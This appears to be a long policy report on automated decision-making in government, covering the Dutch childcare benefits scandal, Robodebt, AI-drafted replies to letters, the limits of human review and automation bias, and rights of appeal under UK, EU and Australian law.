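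"Eventually" understates the delay, since the 232 families lost their benefit in 2014 and the Council of State changed its reading in 2019. Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) calls the opinion evasive but credits it with identifying weak parliamentary scrutiny and a poor flow of information within government. Palmen's memo illustrates the second problem, because its warning did not reach the people who could have used it.

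A second parliamentary inquiry looked beyond childcare benefits to fraud policy and public services. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), concluded that the state had violated fundamental rights and that fighting back had been hopeless from the start. According to a speech at the report's presentation, nobody acted on the warning signs (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The committee thought a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow.

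The government took more than nine months to respond to the report. In June 2024 the outgoing cabinet left the substantive answer to its successor. In October the MP Stultiens (2024) asked in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President* why it was taking so long. The answer came on 5 December in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024).

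### The MPs and journalists who kept asking

Omtzigt, the Socialist MP Renske Leijten and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws did much to expose the scandal. They combined parents' accounts with official documents and asked again when the answers did not fit this evidence. During a debate in the 2018–19 session, a member told the Tweede Kamer that it had taken five years, six sets of written questions, a report by the ombudsman, another by the children's ombudsman and a cancelled debate to get that far.

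The government's information remained unreliable even after the cabinet fell. On 27 October 2021, the day after Amnesty International published its report, Leijten asked for the risk model to be made public. The state secretary said this was impossible within a day. Leijten raised the matter again on 23 November, and three days later parliament received an explanation of the model with more than 70 documents.

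On 8 December 2021 the government wrongly told parliament that the benefits office's CAF investigations had not used the model. After journalists asked more questions, the office looked again, and in April 2022 the state secretary admitted that its staff had added risk scores to signals of possible fraud, which they could share with CAF investigators. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already reported in July 2020 that staff occasionally requested these scores when they investigated such signals. Checking the draft answer against that report, which had been public for 17 months, could have prevented the mistake.

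If the government had used AI to match these questions to standard replies, Omtzigt would probably have kept asking, since the answer he got in 2017 already defended the policy much as a standard reply would. The greater risk is to an MP who writes once, for one constituent, and accepts a confidently worded reply. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. It did not correct this statement until April 2019, so a standard reply based on it could have been wrong for 21 months.

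The consistency of standard replies could also have helped to hide the problem. When officials answer separately, their accounts may contradict each other, and a reporter or an MP can ask why. If every answer comes from the same false line, the answers agree, and only outside evidence can expose them. But software could also have searched for contradictions before an answer went out, and it might have found the error of December 2021.

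### Did the law do more harm than the model?

The scandal was arguably mainly about a harsh law. The 232 families lost their benefit because of an investigation into their childminding agency. The office used the model only to select claims for checking, not for the final settlement after the end of the year. Amnesty International, the model's strongest critic, does not blame all the harm on it.

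The all-or-nothing reading had a much larger effect on the size of the debts. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff check 1,000 claims and every error they find is the mother's €100 shortfall. They find 100 errors if they pick the claims at random and 300 if the model picks them. The totals show how the two causes combine.

| Total that parents must repay | Proportionate reading | All-or-nothing reading |
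|---|---|---|
| Claims picked at random | €9,000 | €1.08 million |
| Claims picked by the model | €27,000 | €3.24 million |

In this example, the model triples the total, while the strict reading multiplies it by 120. The office would still have ruined families without the model, but most parents with small errors would have owed small amounts under a proportionate rule.

The objection needs two qualifications. The model influenced who was harmed, partly by nationality, which would have been wrong even if every debt had been €90. The law was also less rigid than the office made it. The Council of State found room for proportionality in 2019, so officials and judges could have found it earlier. It is more accurate to blame a harsh reading of the law than the law itself. Many people kept applying that reading because everyone else did.

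A drafting tool would have repeated this reading, as it would have repeated Robodebt's standard lines, and in 2017 the courts would have backed it. More accurate drafts would not have helped the parents, who needed someone able to see that losing €10,800 over a €100 mistake was absurd and allowed to act on it. Palmen noticed that the office had treated families unjustly, but could only advise. A department could at least set its software to pass on any letter describing a consequence out of proportion to the mistake, and give the official who receives it the power to decide differently.

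### Compensation in 2026

The remedy also had difficulty with individual consideration. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. A fixed sum spared victims another long investigation before they received any money. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and the government had paid 19,000.

But a quick payment with little checking can also go to the wrong people. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents were wrongly recognised as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that each received €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry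 will not ask for the money back, which is understandable after what happened to families who received unexpected demands for repayment.

Parents who lost more than the standard payment covers can claim additional damages, which requires someone to look at what happened to them. By 2026 the government had finished nearly all its full assessments of who was a victim, and these claims were moving faster through MijnHerstel, a government route that opened the previous winter, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026).

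The other main route is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. In September 2026 it was settling about 300 claims a month, but it needed to settle at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply a queue of about 10,000 claims, which would take until the summer of 2029 to clear at 300 a month. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the MP Moinat pointed out to the government that parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation started on their claim.

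Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary responsible. She has set up a task force to increase the foundation's capacity, and she replied to Moinat in October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Moinat over een artikel in Trouw* (Palmen-Schlangen, 2026).

Reform of the rules has also been slow. In 2020 Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, which lets the office depart from certain rules when they would be seriously unfair. In October 2026 the government proposed changes to the compensation law. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the bill clarifies the steps parents and municipalities go through, the deadlines that apply and the support available. Parents who have moved abroad would get support on the same terms as those in the Netherlands.

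The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, in a case the children had brought. Eight days later, three MPs from different parties put questions to the government about the judgment (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

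## What human review has to include

The Dutch benefits office had people decide the claims that its risk model selected, but didn't give them the scores or the reasons for the selection. In Robodebt's later phases, staff carried out a manual step before the software averaged anyone's income. Both governments could truthfully have said that a human was in the loop. Departments that draft letters with AI now promise the same thing, and the value of that promise depends on what the human does.

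Suppose a grandmother writes to the Department for Education. Her two grandsons have just moved in with her, and she asks whether they can have free school meals before a court decides who will look after them. An AI tool drafts an accurate explanation of which families qualify but doesn't mention the pending court decision.

### From a possible veto to a fresh decision

At its weakest, a promise of human review means only that a person could intervene. The tool emails replies by itself, and an official watching a dashboard can stop a reply that looks wrong, but is unlikely to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "on the loop" rather than in it. A person "over the loop" is even less involved, and only sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

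An official can approve every reply while checking very little. If she sees only the draft, she will find it polite and correct, and may click "approve" within seconds. If she also opens the grandmother's email, she can see that the draft ignores the court case and add a paragraph. Or she can read the email first and decide for herself what the grandmother needs to know before looking at the draft.

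For a question about term dates, comparing the draft with the letter is enough, and deciding the answer afresh would waste time. Deciding afresh matters more when the answer depends on discretion, as it should have for the Dutch parents. An official who starts from a drafted refusal may check whether the refusal is clear and forget to ask whether it is right.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can change the outcome only if she has enough time, the original letter, relevant knowledge and the authority to depart from the draft. She also needs to know that departing from it won't count against her.

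According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Sterz and colleagues offer a similar list, arguing that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means being able to change what happens, and epistemic access means understanding enough to know when to do so. The last two requirements concern the reviewer's state of mind. An official who has the letter, the knowledge and the authority to change a reply may still be too tired or bored to check the sixtieth draft of the day properly.

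Reviewers must see the original letter because a draft can leave things out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal drafting, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. A reviewer can check an invented citation against the record, but nothing in the draft points to a missing fact, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find it. Some omissions are easier to find in correspondence. The grandmother's email mentions the court, so an official only has to read it. But if the tool missed an exception on page 90 of a briefing pack, the official must search the pack herself.

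All this takes longer than the one minute per reply that the Department for Education expects, and careful review may use up much of the time saved. A Dartmouth University study of 146,000 real messages between patients and doctors found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save (reported in Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*).

Extra work can penalise an official for rejecting a draft, even if nobody reprimands her. If approving takes one click and rejecting means half an hour of writing, each rejection makes it harder to meet a daily target. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of this by asking 2,784 Americans, recruited online, to check suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion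 as wrong, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Online workers have less at stake than officials, but the extra effort in the experiment was also much less than writing a letter takes. A department could make it easier for reviewers to reject a draft by letting them pass it to a separate drafting team and by leaving rejected drafts out of their targets.

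### Doctors who checked AI drafts

The experiment most like a department's use of a drafting tool comes from medicine, where more than 100 American health systems use AI to help staff answer patients' messages. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

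One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two each missed an emergency. In one case, a patient had described signs of a possible blood clot. In the other, the draft treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the child's emergency. Each doctor had four errors to find, and together the doctors caught at most 26 of the 80, just under a third. One doctor caught all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

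Officials do much the same task, and some of the errors have close equivalents in government letters. The vaccination advice is like the out-of-date school meal rate. The reply about a stomach bug and the one that told a head teacher why attendance matters both address the apparent subject but miss what the writer was reporting.

The comparison is limited because the study tested only twenty doctors, and no real patients were waiting for answers. A junior official probably knows less about most policies than a doctor knows about medicine, and so would miss more errors. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, and the researchers suspected that the many good drafts had made the doctors less watchful. Officials reviewing drafts from a tool that makes mistakes in only 5% of them would have even more reason to relax.

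### Training, experience and agreement

Staff training in AI does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the average score on the cases with flawed advice was about 23 points lower.

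Knowledge of the subject helps more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Reading a mammogram is harder than noticing that a letter has gone unanswered, so officials may do better. But people defer more to AI when its output is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An official covering for a colleague in another team may find the draft's policy claims very hard to check.

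*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

Health staff also reject many drafts in practice. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they received. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker counted 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that staff used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Staff may have used drafts more often for easy messages, but the difference suggests some judgement. A few kinds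 of error, including failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The Department for Education expects its tool to handle 80% of queries, which leaves much less room for rejecting drafts.

Experiments on public decisions suggest that people may accept bad advice because they agree with it. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice and followed it in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

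Older experiments on decisions about teachers found no simple automation bias. When other evidence contradicted a prediction of a teacher's performance, people were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source made no significant difference.

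These experiments did not involve editing letters, but the finding matters for correspondence. An official who has defended the attendance rules for three years may approve a draft that defends them again. She would have approved the same draft from a colleague, so warning her about automation bias would not help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. A catch rate measured in a hospital therefore cannot replace one measured in a correspondence unit.

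### Ben Green's objection

A rule that requires human review may do harm if that review often fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that people keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". It argues that all of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, an assumption that the vast majority of the evidence contradicts. The EU's later AI Act at least mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

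Green's main concern is that the mistaken assumption may make an agency feel safe adopting a flawed tool because a person will check the results, even though the agency would not let the tool decide alone. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the operators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible.

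Departments can shift blame for letters in a similar way. The Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that whoever holds the software licence must review what the tool produces. Suppose an official who has one minute to review each draft sends a letter quoting an outdated rate for school meals. The mistake is formally hers, but her manager set the pace and a policy team had not updated the briefing pack.

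Green's case is weaker for letters than for the tools he mainly discusses, which predict things such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Agencies adopt those tools because the tools predict better than staff do, so staff have to check a tool that is better at the task than they are. Departments adopt drafting tools mainly to save time. An official who knows the policy could have written the reply, and can often tell whether the draft answers the citizen's or legislator's letter. But the American doctors could also have written the replies they were checking, and most of them missed the errors.

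Other researchers accept that oversight often fails and try to establish when it works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups the factors that help or hinder oversight by whether they concern the system's design, the individual reviewer or the working environment. Green accepts that such improvements are possible. He cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and research in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Officials could similarly list the questions in a letter before seeing the software's draft.

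Green doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, and he argues that even perfect reviewers would not justify a tool that violates people's rights. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool for high-stakes decisions, that the tool is appropriate and that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case. This process would be excessive for a tool that answers questions about term dates. But it seems reasonable to expect at least evidence that reviewers catch a tool's mistakes if it drafts replies to complaints or debt disputes.

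### How many wrong letters get through

Suppose a tool drafts 800 letters a month, 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of these. They correct 24 of the 40 faulty drafts and send the other 16. The table shows how many faulty letters would be sent at different catch rates, and the rate of serious errors at which officials working without the tool would send as many.

| Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong letters sent per month | Equivalent human-only error rate |
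|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 5% |
| 30% | 28 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 16 | 2% |
| 80% | 8 | 1% |
| 95% | 2 | 0.25% |

Departments do not seem to publish an error rate for letters that people write unaided, so any comparison has to assume one. If officials get 2% of letters wrong, AI drafts are just as accurate when reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and the department saves time. If officials get only 1% wrong, the tool doubles the number of wrong letters at the same catch rate. If reviewers caught errors as rarely as the American doctors did, about 27 wrong letters would go out, and the tool would improve accuracy only if officials had been getting more than 3.4% wrong.

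Reviewers can also spoil good drafts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If officials introduced a serious error into 1% of the 760 sound drafts, they would send about eight more wrong letters, bringing the total to 24.

An overall catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors reviewers miss. Suppose 30 of the 40 faulty drafts contain a wrong fact and ten ignore the writer's question, and that reviewers catch 70% of the wrong facts but only 30% of the ignored questions. They still catch 24 errors, or 60%. But seven of the 16 people who receive a faulty letter get no answer to their question, compared with ten of the 40 before review.

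A more accurate tool could make reviewers less alert and still lead to fewer wrong letters. If 1% of drafts were faulty and reviewers caught 20% of the errors, six or seven wrong letters would go out each month instead of 16. Most of that improvement would come from the tool, since reviewers would correct fewer than two drafts a month. At five minutes a draft, they would spend about 42 hours on review for each error they caught, which would make review an obvious target for a manager looking for savings.

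### Testing a claim of human review

The easiest check is the edit rate, the share of drafts that officials change before sending. A rate close to zero means that either the drafts are excellent or nobody is reading them. A high rate does not prove that officials are checking carefully. In the American experiment, between seven and nine of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least 13 missed each error. So at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in.

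Many edits have nothing to do with accuracy. A doctor quoted in *Editing with AI* (2025) said that the drafts needed little modification, "but I still change it to sound more natural for the patient". *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that the number of edits can also depend on whether experts believe a person or an AI wrote the text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them, so a high edit rate may just mean that the drafts are poor. A department would learn more from recording which edits corrected a fact or answered a question the draft had missed than from counting edits.

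Software can also log how long an official spends on each draft. Four seconds proves that nobody read it, but a longer time may include interruptions such as a phone call. Logging whether the official opened the original letter and the source passages is more useful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the value of such look-ups, using AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewers caught none of the planted errors without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Reviewers who were told that 3% of drafts were faulty, when the true figure was 30%, made about seven fewer look-ups. Officials may behave differently, but a department that keeps telling staff how accurate its tool is could be discouraging them from checking. Logs also cannot reveal a mistake in the source itself.

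The department can measure the catch rate directly by planting known mistakes in a few drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. It stops any draft that still contains a planted mistake before it goes out. If it plants 20 mistakes in a month and reviewers catch 12, the measured rate is 60%, but with so few drafts the true rate could reasonably be between 36% and 81%. If it plants 100 over five months and reviewers catch 60, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%.

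This test covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, and a wrong date is easier to plant than a subtly missed question. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. A department's test should therefore include drafts that leave something out. Staff who expect a test may also check more carefully than usual, so a single announced exercise would overstate how well they normally check. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, officials will have a reason to reject sound drafts to be safe.

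To find errors that nobody planted, a second reader can compare letters with replies without knowing what the first reader found. With the catch rates in the example, two independent readers would together miss about eight of the 40 errors, about five of them ignored questions. They can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose each reader finds 24 errors, including 16 that both find. Multiplying 24 by 24 and dividing by 16 gives an estimate of 36 errors in total. Together they have found 32 different errors, so they would conclude that they missed four, when they had missed eight.

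The estimate is too low because both readers tend to find the easy errors. They may also rely on the same out-of-date source, so the second reader should check facts against the latest published figures instead of the briefing pack.

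## Notice, appeal and correction

Even careful reviewers will miss some wrong letters. Recipients can challenge these letters in several ways, but choosing the wrong way can cost them money.

### Four routes of challenge

Suppose DWP cuts a man's benefit because it has counted his brother's savings as his. He has four main routes.

| Route | Who looks at the case | What it can achieve | Main limit |
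|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The department's complaints staff | An apology, an explanation, sometimes compensation | Leaves the benefit decision in place |
| Internal review ("mandatory reconsideration") | Another DWP official | A new decision | He should normally ask within a month |
| Appeal | An independent tribunal | A decision that DWP must follow in his case | Normally only after the internal review |
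| Ombudsman investigation | An independent investigator | A finding of poor administration and a recommended remedy | Cannot overturn the benefit decision |

He can use more than one route, but only a review or an appeal is designed to restore his benefit. The one-month limit for requesting a review keeps running while the complaints team investigates.

Few people get as far as a tribunal. Carney calculates that about 400 of Australia's 794,000 Robodebt debts, or one in 2,000, reached external review. People first had to go through an internal review, which the department allows itself 49 days to complete and which sometimes takes much longer. During Robodebt, officials also avoided making the formal final decision that would have let people appeal.

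### How sorting and drafting escape the safeguards

Departments can argue that correspondence tools do not need a route of challenge at all:

1. People have a right to be told about an automated decision, and to contest it, only if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. Sorting a letter or drafting a reply is not such a decision.
3. So the person who wrote the letter has no right to be told about the sorting or drafting, or to contest it.

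UK transparency records have a field called "Appeals and review". The Department for Work and Pensions entered "N/A" for its Whitemail tools because the output "does not positively or negatively affect the award of benefit". The Foreign Office also entered "N/A". The Department for Education answered that the person can write back with further questions, but an official may use the same tool and briefing pack to answer the second email.

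The argument has some merit, because if every label were open to appeal, officials would spend their time on disputes about whether an email belonged under passports or travel. Even Carney, a strong critic of automation in welfare, would not allow individual appeals against software that picks out cases for fraud investigation. He argues that such software does no more harm than a human investigator does by choosing which cases to look at first. He would instead have a regulator check it for bias.

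By the same reasoning, people should be able to challenge a label or a reply that does harm of its own. Both can.

### A request for review filed as a complaint

DWP's decision to cut the man's benefit is dated 1 September, so he has until 1 October to ask for a reconsideration. On 10 September he writes that he is disgusted with the way staff spoke to him, that the savings are his brother's, and that somebody should look at this again. He does not use the word "reconsideration", but his letter still counts as a request for one as well as a complaint.

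A tool that gives each letter only one label will probably label his a complaint, because it opens angrily. On 3 October the complaints team apologises for the rudeness and explains that it cannot change benefit decisions, so the man assumes that he has lost.

Legally, he asked in time, whatever label the letter got, and DWP can accept late requests for up to 13 months after a decision if there is a good reason. But before he can appeal, he normally needs a notice giving the result of the reconsideration, and DWP will not issue one while nobody there knows that he asked. If he has kept a copy of the letter, a welfare adviser might spot the mistake. Without an adviser, he will probably stay on the lower benefit, and the tool will have affected his award even though it calculated nothing.

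Human staff can also miss a request for review. Carney cites research by Gráinne McKeever on British claimants who typed their review requests into the online journal and got a late reply or none. Software could do better than a hurried clerk if it could give a letter two labels, or flag every letter that disputes a decision, whatever else the letter contains. DWP's sorting tool has nine labels, but its record gives only a couple of examples, such as change of address, so outsiders cannot tell whether "disputes a decision" is one of them.

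### A reply that stops someone from applying

A woman who looks after her father asks whether she can get Carer's Allowance while taking a college course for ten hours a week. The rule excludes people who study for 21 hours or more a week, so her course does not disqualify her. But the drafting tool uses a summary that wrongly excludes all students, an official approves the draft, and she never applies.

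Because she made no claim, DWP has made no decision, and she has nothing to take to a review or a tribunal. She would have been better off applying and being refused, since a formal refusal comes with an explanation of how to challenge it.

Carer's Allowance is worth about £85 a week, and DWP can normally backdate a claim by only three months. If a carer is wrongly told in a reply that she doesn't qualify, and learns the truth a year later, she has lost nine months' money, or about £3,300. She is unlikely to complain sooner, because she believes the reply.

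### UK law since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's rule on automated decisions with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

An organisation may now generally let software make a significant decision about someone, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. These rules apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement".

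The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has drafted guidance on what these terms mean. It consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). The draft does not bind the courts, but it suggests the departments' argument is weaker than their transparency records imply.

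The man's letter could meet all three of the draft's tests. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion, reached after analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. One example in ICO's *What is ADM* is software that triages patients by predicted risk, which is fairly similar to sorting letters by what people have written about themselves.

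To judge whether a decision's effect is significant, the regulator considers the person's finances and access to essential services, among other things. It accepts that the same kind of decision may matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others. An organisation that cannot confidently tell these groups apart should give everyone the safeguards. DWP is in that position with its mail, because most wrong labels cause a short delay but a few cause someone to lose a benefit.

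Human involvement is harder to judge. In the draft, the ICO expects a person with the authority to change the outcome to consider the relevant facts in every case, and rules out occasional spot checks. DWP writes that its agents "have a quick sight of the label" and pass the document on, which probably falls short. DWP could argue that somebody reads the letter later, while there is still time to correct the label. A court might accept this, at least if the later reader can send the letter to the right team.

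An official approved the reply to the woman. If he checked it properly, the new safeguards do not apply, even though the reply cost her £3,300. If he clicked "approve" after four seconds, she could argue that no human was meaningfully involved. DWP should then have told her about the automated decision and let her contest it, assuming a court would treat an informal reply as a decision. She cannot tell which happened. The draft advises organisations to record how a human was involved, and without that record DWP would struggle to prove that the official's involvement was meaningful.

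A department therefore has two reasons to claim human review, because the claim reassures the public and takes the tool outside these rules. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect. They could use this power to bring misfiled letters under the rules or to exclude them.

Even if no one had made a decision, the man could make a data protection complaint that DWP recorded his letter inaccurately. New rules on how organisations handle these complaints were due to start on 19 June 2026, according to a business guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A complaint might get the label corrected, but it would not restore his benefit.

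### SCHUFA and the EU's AI Act

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The EU's highest court considered the scope of this right in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a lender then refused them a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

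On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would be unable to get the score explained. The agency would not have to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

Letter writers can fall into a similar gap. The complaints team does not know why the man's letter came to it, and the people who run the sorting tool never deal with him. If staff nearly always follow the label, he could cite the ruling to argue that the labelling was the decision. The argument could fail, because the case concerned a prediction about a person and an obvious refusal, and British courts do not have to follow the ruling.

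The EU's AI Act could help more people because its right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a human took part, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. But the right applies only to decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, such as software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include sorting letters. Even in a listed area, a system can escape the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, and the Act gives classifying incoming documents as an example. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores benefit claimants' vulnerability might be harder to exempt than one that detects changes of address.

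The EU has also delayed much of the Act. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit eligibility. Systems intended for public authorities and already in use by then must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay covers the duties to provide human oversight and to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

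The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, which the amendment did not change. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that dates the amendment does not specifically mention stay the same, so people have formally had this right since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an authority could argue that the right does not cover any systems yet.

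### Australia's reforms since Robodebt

In 2023 the Australian government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Two of the most important, however, were only to "consider" a law on automated decisions and a body to audit them. In July 2026 ministers promised to develop a framework for federal agencies, but Carney found too little detail in the promise to be optimistic.

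The government has done more about appeals. In 2024 it replaced the tribunal whose rulings Human Services had applied only to individual cases. The president of the new Administrative Review Tribunal must tell ministers and departments about problems that affect many people, and the department then has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal can also publish important rulings without naming the people involved. Since 2025, agency heads and their staff have had a duty to help the ombudsman.

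The first referral concerned software that caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments by assigning people's earnings to the wrong fortnights. Officials suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly, unlike their predecessors in Robodebt. But the council that could have held an inquiry decided not to.

Carney's doubts about the reforms come partly from the scale of automation. Robodebt could raise 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously raised in a year. If one in 2,000 reached a tribunal, that would be ten appeals a week. The tribunal can now report a pattern it notices in those ten, but he wants a regulator that looks for errors without waiting for anyone to appeal. He also wants the public to have unrestricted access to the algorithms used in welfare. He admits that the obstacle is political, because governments prepare large savings measures in secret,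 so outsiders are unlikely to examine one before its launch.

In Australia, the man's misfiled letter and the woman's reply would give them little to appeal against. Since a High Court ruling in 1990, a reviewable decision has generally had to be "final or operative and determinative". The government consulted on this definition in late 2024 but had not widened it by mid-2026.

### Notice as the condition of appeal

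The man cannot contest a label he does not know exists. In January 2025 The Guardian reported that, according to DWP's data protection assessment of Whitemail, the people whose letters the system processed "do not need to know" about their involvement.

DWP published its transparency record for the tool ten months later, on 27 November 2025. The record helps journalists and charities, but the man is unlikely to find it, and he could not learn from it which label his letter got. DWP also wrote in the record that it had identified no key risk at any stage.

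There are reasonable arguments for not telling people that software sorted their letters, but they don't justify withholding the result of the sorting from the letter's writer. Sorting post is ordinary office work, and people don't expect to be told which clerk opened their letter. Some people might also be less frank about suicidal thoughts if they knew that software would read what they wrote.

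Finding out about a tool later can take years. Legal Action Group describes how the charity Public Law Project investigated Home Office software that flags marriages for investigation as possible shams. Couples received only a letter saying they were under investigation. The charity sent freedom of information requests from 2020 to 2022, and one response arrived nearly eight months after it asked for an internal review. The Home Office disclosed two of the tool's eight criteria. In early 2023 the charity learned there were now six, and it could not tell whether the two it knew about were still among them.

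From 10 December 2026, privacy policies in Australia must disclose when an organisation uses people's information in a computer program to make decisions that significantly affect them, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such decisions. Carney notes that this may reveal that a tool exists, but not how it works. A new provision for disability support is more useful because it requires the notice of any decision made by a computer program to say so.

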